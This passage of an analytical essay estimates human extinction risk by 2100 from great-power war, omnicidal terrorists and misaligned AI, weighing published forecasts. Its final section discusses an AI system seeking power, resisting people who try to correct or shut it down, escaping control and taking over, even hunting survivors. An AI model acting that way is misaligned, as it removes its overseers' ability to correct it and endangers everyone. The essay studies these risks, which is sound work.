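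Grilo granted some of this in theory, since the models are mutually incompatible, but he objected to weighting them equally. The average risk across his 33 curves was about one in ten trillion. Adding a 34th, with an annual risk of 0.02%, raised the average to about one in 150,000. He would give that curve almost no weight, and he noted that medians have outperformed means for combining forecasts on Metaculus.

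He is right that equal weights are indefensible here. The unweighted mean of his 100 best fits compounds to an extinction risk of nearly 10% by 2100, ten times the estimate that Clare had already abandoned as too high. History helps rule out the worst curves, such as those that imply a 5% annual risk. But Clare's annual risk of 0.0124% implies a 93% chance of surviving the 601 years in the Conflict Catalog, so humanity's survival hardly counts against his model. Data on past wars can't bring the model's weight close to zero. The weight has to depend instead on whether there is a believable way for a war to leave no survivors.

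### From collapse to extinction

Luisa Rodriguez approached this from the other end. She took the damage from a catastrophe as given and asked whether the survivors of a collapsed civilisation would die out within about a generation. She considered three cases:

| Killed at the outset | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
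| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

The 99.99% case already combines a severe nuclear winter or asteroid impact with biological weapons. Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not at some point between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, before counting damage to the climate or infrastructure. Her main reasons are that leftover supplies would give survivors time to learn to feed themselves, that many would already know how because between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers today, and that survivors would be scattered. A drought or epidemic that killed one group would therefore leave most of the others unharmed. A population needs only 100 to 1,000 people to recover, if the sexes are reasonably balanced.

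Rodriguez's own post includes counter-evidence. More than 100 well-equipped men on the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic and died because they didn't know how to hunt there, although the Inuit had lived in the area for generations. Other expeditions failed in much milder places. Rodriguez accepts that most people alive today would be just as ignorant, but extinction would also require everyone with the right knowledge to die.

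Rodriguez supposes that 8 million people survive in 800 scattered groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 0.99^80, or 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%. She finds it hard to believe that a group of 100,000 or more would face a 99% chance of dying out.

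She acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that the groups' chances of survival are independent. If there is a 2% chance that the sky stays dark too long for any group to feed itself, the probability of extinction is at least 2%, however many groups there are and however good their chances would otherwise be. So the number of groups matters less than the chance of a single cause that kills all of them, and in a war the obvious candidate is nuclear winter.

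### Nuclear winter

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities and industrial sites rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sun for years, so harvests fail far from the fighting. Climate scientists disagree about how bad it would be. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot to form and spread, so they predict a milder effect. In 2023 the world had about 12,500 warheads, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s.

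Even if the larger of Xia's figures is right, close to 3 billion people would survive, an outcome between Rodriguez's 50% and 90% cases. Rodriguez expects the effects on farming to last a decade at most. She thinks people could live during that time on stored food, fishing and crops that don't depend on warmth or regular rain, and that parts of the Southern Hemisphere might stay fit for ordinary farming. She doesn't expect fallout to be widespread enough to kill everyone or to reduce fertility to the point of extinction. The dispute over soot therefore matters mostly for whether a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and much less for whether that catastrophe would lead to extinction.

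Forecasts for this step vary widely. Clare and Martin cite Metaculus forecasters who gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if 1,000 or more warheads detonated, and a 2% chance of extinction on a similar question. Together these imply about a 4% chance of extinction once 4 billion people are dead. Few people had made forecasts, and Clare and Martin think the 45% is too high. Grilo's separate model of nuclear war puts the annual risk of extinction from it at 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in 2 billion. He suspects that people asked about events they don't understand tend to pick a number between 1% and 99% without seriously considering far smaller ones. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 2%, but it isn't evidence for his own figure, which depends on the details of his model being right.

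### Do ordinary wars stop in time?

Arden Koehler of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours objected to Clare's extrapolation, arguing that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead. Clare had also wondered how the Second World War could have killed every farmer in Australia. *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low*, an informal forum post, goes further and puts all known risks other than AI below 0.01% for the next hundred years. It argues that people in bunkers would survive anything except an agent that hunted them down or a planet left uninhabitable for thousands of years.

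For conventional war, this argument is very strong. Political scientists have suggested that the size of past wars was limited because public opposition grows as a war draws in more people, and nobody can manage an unlimited number of fronts and alliances. In the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, more than half of Paraguay's population may have died, but no amount of further fighting with the weapons of the time could have threatened people on other continents.

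Koehler later explained that she had been thinking of war without nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, which 80,000 Hours treats as separate problems. The argument is somewhat weaker for wars that involve them, because smoke in the atmosphere and infections can keep killing people after a ceasefire. Clare and Martin conclude that technology no longer puts an upper limit on the deaths from a war. The lack of a limit means that extinction is possible, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely it is.

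A war fought with several of these weapons at once is the hardest case for the view that ordinary wars leave survivors. Different people tend to survive each weapon. Those with food stores or good fishing are more likely to survive famine, and those without visitors are more likely to escape disease. Suppose, for illustration, that hunger leaves 10% of humanity alive, disease leaves 1%, and automated weapons leave 10%. If the three are independent, one person in 10,000 survives all of them, or 800,000 people. This is Rodriguez's 99.99% case, in which she still thinks extinction fairly unlikely. Another 99% of those survivors would have to die to leave 8,000.

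The three wouldn't be independent. A remote island with its own fishing fleet has a good chance of escaping all of them, so more people would survive than the multiplication gives. But hungry people leave their refuges to look for food and carry infections with them, so one weapon can destroy people's protection against another. It isn't clear which effect is larger. One reply to the forum post objected that the post treats a failure to imagine how everyone could die as evidence that it can't happen. This is a good reason not to lower the probability to Grilo's level.

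The Metaculus forecasts for nuclear war, 2.86% for a catastrophe and 0.06% for near-extinction, imply that about 2% of such catastrophes would become near-extinctions. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that a near-extinction leads to extinction, the chance of extinction given a catastrophe is 2% × 1%, or 0.02%. With the middle values for the other two links in the chain, the probability of extinction is 40% × 5% × 0.02% = 0.0004%. A pessimist who expects wars with many kinds of weapon, and gives extinction a 5% chance after a catastrophe, gets 40% × 5% × 5% = 0.1%.

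A forecaster who gives 90% credence to the lower figure and 10% to the pessimist's gets about 0.01%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the pessimist's figure. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century, but that category includes outcomes that leave many people alive.

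## Estimating extinction from people who want everyone dead

Unlike governments at war, people who want human extinction have no reason to spare the last survivors. But they also have no army and no arsenal, so the main doubt is whether they could ever do it. The estimate has four parts:

P(extinction) ≈ N × m × a × k

N is the number of omnicidal people or groups active before the deadline, m is the chance that a given actor gains the means to kill on a global scale, a is the chance that an actor with the means makes an attempt, and k is the chance that an attempt kills everyone. Suppose that 500 such actors appear by 2100, one in 1,000 gains the means, a fifth of those make an attempt, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. That gives 0.1 expected attempts and a 0.05% chance of extinction.

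The actors' chances of gaining the means aren't independent, because they all depend on the same technology. "One in 1,000" might mean a 10% chance that the technology becomes accessible enough for one actor in 100 to gain the means, and almost no chance of gaining them otherwise. The total is still 0.05%, but the forecaster expects one attempt if the technology becomes accessible and almost none if it doesn't. Decades without an attempt would then be weak evidence about what happens once the means are easy to get.

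### Who would want it

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. To cause extinction on purpose, an agent would have to be both suicidal, in the sense that it doesn't value its own survival, and omnicidal. Torres describes five types of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose, though not all of them meet both conditions:

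| Type | Torres's example | Place in the three-way split |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A machine that uses human bodies as raw material | Misaligned AI |
| Idiosyncratic actors | The two Columbine school killers, had they hated everyone | Omnicidal people |
| Ecoterrorists | A gunman who took hostages in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children | Omnicidal people, if they want no humans left |
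| Religious terrorists | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Depends on whether they expect to survive |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Ordinary escalation, since states are rarely suicidal |

Torres thinks the idiosyncratic actors are probably the most numerous. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among 8 billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They find some comfort in individuals being much less capable than groups. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. They list apocalyptic religion, extreme environmentalism and strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else. Taken literally, that view could imply that killing everyone painlessly would be right. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

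Torres also found no notable group that was both suicidal and omnicidal. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 but attacked no one else. In 2025, a follower of an ideology that opposes all procreation came closer by bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, with conventional explosives.

Surveys of belief are a poor guide to N. In 2010, 41% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, but almost none of them planned to hasten his return. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, the danger comes from believers who think they must bring about the end themselves.

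### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a capable group with omnicidal aims. It had several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

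Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, write that the cult sought biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction". Toby Ord says much the same in *The Precipice*. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, calls the claim false and says that the research record makes this clear.

The evidence mostly supports Thorstad. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Aum's leader, Asahara Shoko, believed the cult had to set off the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. Torres describes a doctrine in which people with "great karma" and those under the cult's protection would survive a third world war. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected to be among the survivors who would rebuild the world.

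If so, everyone's death would have defeated Aum's aims, so the cult does not qualify as an unusual actor. A nuclear war it provoked would count as escalation. Excluding Aum removes the best-known case from N. Such a group could still be dangerous, because people who wrongly believe they have divine protection may take risks that no government would.

R.I.S.E., a radical environmental group, is harder to classify. It planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of its own members. The plan required survivors, but a few dozen would have been enough, and the XPT counts any population below 5,000 as extinction. A forecaster who uses the tournament's definition should therefore count groups like R.I.S.E. as omnicidal.

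### Three routes and a shortage of means

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which terrorists could bring about extinction or the collapse of civilisation:

- *An existential attack* does the damage itself or provokes others into doing it, for example by tricking nuclear powers into a war. Among existing technologies, they think only biotechnology could plausibly give terrorists a direct weapon of their own on this scale.
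- *An existential spoiler* sabotages the defence against some other danger. Their example is a sympathiser inside a space agency who ruins a mission to deflect an asteroid.
- *Systemic harm* is a side effect that the attackers never intended. A limited attack might lead governments to ban research that they later need against a natural pandemic, or to spend so much on counterterrorism that they neglect everything else.

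Terrorists would need the most luck to cause extinction with the methods that require the least skill. Many terrorist groups may be able to sabotage an asteroid mission, but this would cause extinction only if a large enough asteroid were on its way and there were no time for a second mission. An attack that didn't depend on such a coincidence would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, or even one with a state's backing. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that such groups' ambition has vastly exceeded their capability, and that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

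The first-match rule assigns only some of these cases to omnicidal people. A saboteur who wants the asteroid to hit counts, because extinction would not have happened without the sabotage. Terrorists who wanted a change of government and accidentally distracted the world from a pandemic do not.

In a simple model from *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), a biological attack requires several independent steps. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but weak actors greatly outnumber them. The model suggests that if an attack did happen, it would probably come from a powerful actor, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

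To see why, suppose that a government succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a lone attacker 50% of the time. With ten steps, the government completes the chain 35% of the time and the individual 0.1% of the time, so it would take about 360 individuals to match one government. With three steps, the figures are 73% and 12.5%, and six individuals are enough. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out how many of each would want to try.)

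### Snyder-Beattie's breakdown

Andrew Snyder-Beattie has divided the risk of biological catastrophe by actor. His figures cover events that kill a substantial fraction of humanity. They exclude AI as an actor, though he says its share of the risk might come to outweigh that of the other three.

| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents by well-intentioned scientists | 5% | 1–10% |
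| State weapons programmes | 15% | 5–25% |
| Non-state attackers | 80% | 65–95% |

He gives accidents a small share because he thinks a disease able to kill on this scale would take malicious intent and careful design. The one exception he knows of is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some well-meaning scientists were aiming to create eventually.

States have mostly preferred biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and a contagious one could infect their own people. Snyder-Beattie doesn't find this very reassuring, because the Soviet Union worked on contagious weapons anyway. But he considers deliberate use unlikely, and more than 80% of the states' share of his estimate comes from accidents and unauthorised releases.

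Bioterrorism has been rare and has killed very few people. Snyder-Beattie attributes this mostly to the limits of technology. He thinks that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that AI could make them so. His 80% is therefore compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's powerful perpetrator if the chain of steps is long today and gets much shorter. Snyder-Beattie says he wouldn't take the numbers too literally and that they rely on "vibes and heuristics".

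Snyder-Beattie infers that prevention should prioritize keeping poorly resourced attackers away from future weapons. He recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, building better safeguards into AI systems, and spending more on intelligence and disruption, all of which he expects to be easier than verifying a treaty between states. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, complains that general pandemic preparation takes money away from such measures, including tracking unusual equipment purchases. Snyder-Beattie also opposes most research that explores and publishes dangers to keep other scientists from creating them by accident. He thinks well-intentioned research rarely carries severe risks, so the warning isn't worth the information it could give attackers.

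His shares need adjusting before they can be used to split extinction risk. Accidental releases from state programmes belong in the residual. If none of the unauthorised releases were deliberate, the residual would then be at least 17% (5% from civilian accidents and 12% from states). "Non-state attackers" includes people who want territory or a ransom as well as people who want everyone dead. The figures are also for catastrophes, so each share must be multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe of that kind kills everyone.

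That last step could change the order. Snyder-Beattie says the best counterargument to his view of states is that they would probably use such weapons alongside nuclear ones, when existential risk may be highest. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction after a catastrophe is 0.1% for accidents, 0.5% for non-state attacks and 10% for deliberate use by states in the middle of a nuclear war. Deliberate use by states then accounts for 42% of extinctions, up from 3% of catastrophes, and the non-state share falls from 80% to 56%.

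### Three models and their spread

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the absolute probability in 2017, with three very different methods.

The first figure comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.

The second model starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that risky pathogen research in the United States would accidentally cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four to cover the rest of the world. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

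The third model uses power laws to extrapolate from past attacks and wars. The chance that a chemical or biological attack causes at least x casualties is roughly x^−0.5, so for 5 billion it is about 0.000014. If there is one attack a year, and an attack that kills more than 5 billion people has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the annual risk is 0.000014 × 10% = 0.0000014. The model includes a similar calculation for biological warfare.

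| Model | Risk over a century | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2% (by 2100) | All engineered pandemics |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | Accidents and misuse |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% | Attacks by non-state actors |
| Power law, war | 0.005% | Biological warfare |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Only the terrorism row is mainly about people who want everyone dead. The war row belongs under escalation, and the other two rows mix deliberate attacks with accidents.

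The terrorism figure depends on the curve continuing unchanged from a handful of victims to billions, which is also a weakness of Clare's extrapolation from wars. It counts at least one casualty for every incident, although many incidents were hoaxes or threats. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. The formula also combines the injured with the dead. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, but nearly all of those people survived. Correcting these two errors would lower the estimate. However, the models leave out what Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future risk, technology that puts advanced weapons within many more people's reach.

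### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks even these low estimates have little credible support. Gryphon's report is about a thousand pages long, but it never mentions existential risk, and the deadliest outbreak it models kills 80 million people. The step from there to extinction is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own assumption.

Thorstad mainly criticises Ord, who gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is about 240 times the terrorism figure above, although it also covers accidents, state weapons and outcomes short of extinction. Thorstad finds that Ord's case consists mostly of facts that sceptics also accept: biotechnology is improving, laboratories have accidents, and the Soviet Union had a large weapons programme. He adds that Ord leaves out how far the Soviet programme fell short of a weapon that could change the outcome of a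 battle. He also argues that even if Aum had wanted extinction, that would establish only a motive, and Ord would still need to show that advances in biotechnology will provide the means.

Commenters replied that by 2085 amateur biology might be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have direct evidence of this yet. Another reader objected that Thorstad cites only a few groups of researchers to support the claim that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of estimates like Ord's.

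Thorstad is right that a list of worrying facts doesn't justify an estimate of 1 in 30. But the weakness of that argument isn't evidence for an extremely low estimate. A very low estimate needs its own support, because the relevant technology is changing and past attackers may have been the wrong people to study.

### Would omnicidal attackers leave a record?

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, thinks that past attacks are a poor guide to the risk from people who want everyone dead. The deadliest terrorist attack killed about 3,000 people, and the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five. Most terrorists use violence for political ends, so a small attack can be worthwhile to them. But someone who believes that the world would be better without humans, perhaps out of concern for animals or to end suffering, would see a small attack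 as causing misery without bringing extinction any closer. Such people would wait until they had a decent chance of killing everyone, so they would not appear in the data before then.

Kaufman accepts that people who want everyone dead are rare, but he worries that they are disproportionately common among serious, technically minded people who could work in secret for years. If he is right, a curve fitted to past attacks describes a different group from the people he is worried about.

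One reply to Kaufman was that experts in well-equipped laboratories may be more dangerous than the amateurs with chatbots he worries about. For example, the FBI attributed the anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on defences against biological attack. Kaufman agreed that experts may be more dangerous today, but he expects this to change because the number of people in top laboratories is roughly constant while biology is becoming accessible to many others.

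Another commenter accused him of a bias toward drama, arguing that killing everyone is much harder than killing 95% of people and that large institutions are far more likely than a secret cell to kill millions. Concentrating on fanatics could therefore divert attention from likelier disasters. This is a good argument about where to spend money, but it hardly affects an estimate of extinction, because an institution that would never try to kill everyone may add less to that risk than a cell that would.

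The commenter also doubted that any disease could kill everyone. Kaufman declined to make the full case that one could, because publishing it might help an attacker, and deferred to the biologist Kevin Esvelt. He conceded that anyone who doesn't trust experts who withhold their reasons should be much more sceptical than he is. So the public can't check the part of his argument that determines k.

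Kaufman's patient attacker would also have to succeed at the first serious attempt, without learning from smaller ones. Aum had money, trained scientists and several tries, and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. Kaufman's argument is a good reason not to infer from the historical record that N is zero, but a much weaker reason to raise m or k.

### What AI changes

AI could raise m by giving attackers knowledge that used to take years of training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who fears that many people would kill millions if it were easy, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". The article adds that the evidence for such warnings is limited. In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that existing studies were often speculative and concluded that the models of the time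 posed no immediate risk.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how a given amount of AI help would change the risk from lone attackers and very small groups. He multiplied the number of capable people by the chance that one of them tries in a given year and the chance that the attack grows into an epidemic. Without AI help, he put the probability of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15% a year. He then assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus and also helped with planning. The number of capable people rose elevenfold, but the annual probability rose only sevenfold, to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people were less likely to try than the specialists. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

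At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic by 2100 would be roughly even. But Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, or about 0.03% of humanity, and it covers attackers with any motive. If one such epidemic in 100,000 killed everyone, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be less than 0.001%.

The best direct evidence on novices is a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave some participants AI models from mid-2025, with the safety filters turned off, and limited others to the internet. Both groups then attempted a series of virology laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than the AI models.

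This result gives no sign that the mid-2025 models helped nearly as much as AI does in Righetti's scenario. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because few people in either group finished and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also can't show how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory skills.

Developers are more worried about later, more capable models. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a company's assessments of its own product, and they concern a different group from the novices in the trial. If AI helps skilled teams first, state programmes and groups like Aum will at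 first benefit more than Amodei's angry individuals.

### Choosing the numbers

The table splits the estimate into the chance that the means of killing everyone become accessible, the expected number of attempts if they do, and the chance that each attempt succeeds. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Sceptic | Middle | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means within reach of small groups by 2100 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
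| Expected omnicidal attempts, if so | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that each attempt kills everyone | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.00001% | 0.05% | about 3% |

The pessimist's column comes close to Ord's 1 in 30, although Ord was estimating a broader outcome with more causes. To get such a high figure from omnicidal people alone, a forecaster has to believe that there is about an even chance of a future in which they make several attempts, and that each attempt would have a real chance of reaching everyone on Earth.

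That chance has the least evidence behind it. Disease has driven species extinct, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite only one mammal, a rat on Christmas Island. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after Europeans brought new diseases, but even a loss on that scale worldwide would leave 160 million people alive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one in ten attacks killing more than 5 billion people would lead to extinction. On that assumption, the middle column's 0.5% requires one attempt in 20 to kill that many, which seems high given Aum's record. If only one attempt in 100 did, the chance of extinction would fall to 0.01%, about the same as the previous section's weighted estimate for great-power war.

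Wanting everyone dead also gives human attackers only a limited advantage. It affects which weapon they look for, but once a disease is spreading, they can do little to direct it toward the people it has missed. An omnicidal group could hunt down the survivors only if it outlasted the catastrophe with its organisation and equipment intact.

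## Estimating extinction from misaligned AI

A human group that set out to kill everyone would probably collapse in the catastrophe it caused, but a misaligned AI might keep operating. Software running in captured data centres doesn't starve or catch diseases, and if it also had robots to keep the power on, it could still be hunting for survivors years later.

AI also differs from other dangerous technologies in that it could pursue goals of its own, which puts it among the unusual actors. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to shut the system down, so an AI system with an unintended goal would have a reason to gain power and resist the people trying to correct it.

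### Agent, tool and accelerant

AI could contribute to extinction by acting on its own aims, by serving as a tool for human attackers, or by making ordinary conflicts start more easily and spread faster. This section covers only AI acting on its own aims. Under the first-match rule, an attack by a cult that got its plans from a chatbot falls in the omnicidal people category, and a war between automated armies that follow orders falls under escalation.

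Estimates of "AI risk" often combine these three categories. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay from 2023, gives a 12% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives by 2070. Half of that risk comes from humans losing control of such a system, and half from other AI-driven catastrophes, including older dangers that AI makes worse. A forecaster who has already raised the figures for war and terrorism to allow for AI would count some of the risk twice by entering the whole 12% under misaligned AI.

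### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the risk from misaligned AI into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed his report and gave their own estimates.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
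| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

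Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings before the fourth premise came true. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from the end of human control that the fifth premise requires.

These figures are old, and by May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10%. The first two premises look especially low now. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes large advances in autonomy and hacking ability within a year. Setting both premises to 95% and keeping the other four unchanged raises the product to 8.9%.

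Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. His total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the next two. They expected people to build dangerous systems but doubted that the failures would get so far. When they estimated the whole argument directly, they gave it 1%, five times the product of their own figures. (Long chains can bias a forecaster toward low totals, since people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability.)

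The sixth premise, that permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe, does not belong in an estimate of extinction. Carlsmith would probably accept it even if people lived comfortably for centuries under machines they could not overrule. He gave the premise 95% and the superforecasters gave it 40%, a disagreement he considers largely philosophical. Without it, the other premises give the probability that humans permanently lose control, which is 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures and 0.5% on the superforecasters'. The forecaster then has to estimate how likely everyone is to die if that happens.

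### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from how humanity might come through. They describe four ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
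- *Oversight*: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each one works, given that those before it have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄).

If each of the four ways of surviving has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. A ninefold difference between the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates for each way of surviving therefore becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the probability of extinction.

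Cappelen and colleagues think all four ways humanity could survive face serious obstacles. AI is attracting so much money and talent that a technical plateau looks doubtful. A ban needs worldwide agreement, which is hard to reach when everyone wants the benefits of AI. Alignment is difficult because powerful systems may compete with people for resources and object to human plans to control them. Oversight has to keep working as the systems improve, and small chances of failure add up. They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even if there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus happens, alignment or oversight must have a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to keep the total risk down to 5%.

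Cappelen and colleagues' figures need two adjustments before they can be used to split extinction risk by 2100. Their definition of destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. They rely on that long period again in their reply to critics to defend their doubts about alignment. A constant risk of 0.01% a year compounds to 26% over 3,000 years but to less than 1% by 2100.

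### How the framing pulls the answer

Both methods multiply the probabilities of conditions that must all hold for a disaster. Carlsmith's conditions are that six premises are true, while the other method's are that four survival stories fail. A forecaster who distrusts all specific stories about the future might give each premise and each survival story a 20% chance of being true. The probability of disaster is then 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%, by Carlsmith's method and 0.8⁴, or about 41%, by the other. The second estimate is about 6,400 times the first, even though the forecaster knows no more about AI when making it.

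Cappelen and colleagues chose their framing partly to make sceptics explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising the arguments for danger. That is fair in a debate, because optimists also rely on guesses about the future. But deciding who has the burden of proof doesn't establish how probable extinction is.

A forecaster can check for the effect by translating one set of figures into the other. Carlsmith's first two premises imply a 48% chance that powerful planning systems are infeasible or that nobody has a strong reason to build them. His third implies a 60% chance that building safe systems isn't much harder than building unsafe ones. His fourth and fifth imply a 74% chance that people contain whatever goes wrong. The chance that all three safeguards fail is 52% × 40% × 26%, which is again 5.4%. A forecaster who accepted his premises but finds 74% far too high has inconsistent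 estimates.

Carlsmith tried something similar by cutting the six-premise argument to three premises and rewriting both versions as reasons to think things will go well. Each time, he estimated the risk at about 5%. He admits that this was a weak test, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### From loss of control to the death of everyone

Not everyone who expects humans to lose control of AI expects extinction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would permanently escape control unless alignment became more robust. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote, according to Axios.

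In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people then alive will die, averaging over the ways this could happen. He gives literal extinction about a 25% chance in that case. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, instead looked for sets of past events that might resemble a takeover by superhuman AI. He too found that the expected degree of AI control was much higher than the probability of extinction, though he calls the exercise rough and its starting points subjective.

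An AI in power might leave survivors for several reasons. It might need human labour until it has enough robots. Its goal might involve people, as it would if developers had trained it to win human approval. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive could also be enough, because sparing a few million would take only a tiny share of the resources of a system that could draw on other planets.

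Levin disagrees with Greenblatt because he thinks humans would fight back. In his view, people would die as a side effect of the machines' industrial growth only if they lost all power almost at once. Otherwise they would resist, and the AI would have a reason to eliminate that resistance. He also doubts that every misaligned system would rationally weigh what it would lose by sparing humanity, since some may behave erratically. He therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total ones. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. If takeovers make up the 37% of cases with the larger death tolls, about 78% of takeovers end in extinction or a tiny remnant, roughly three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction.

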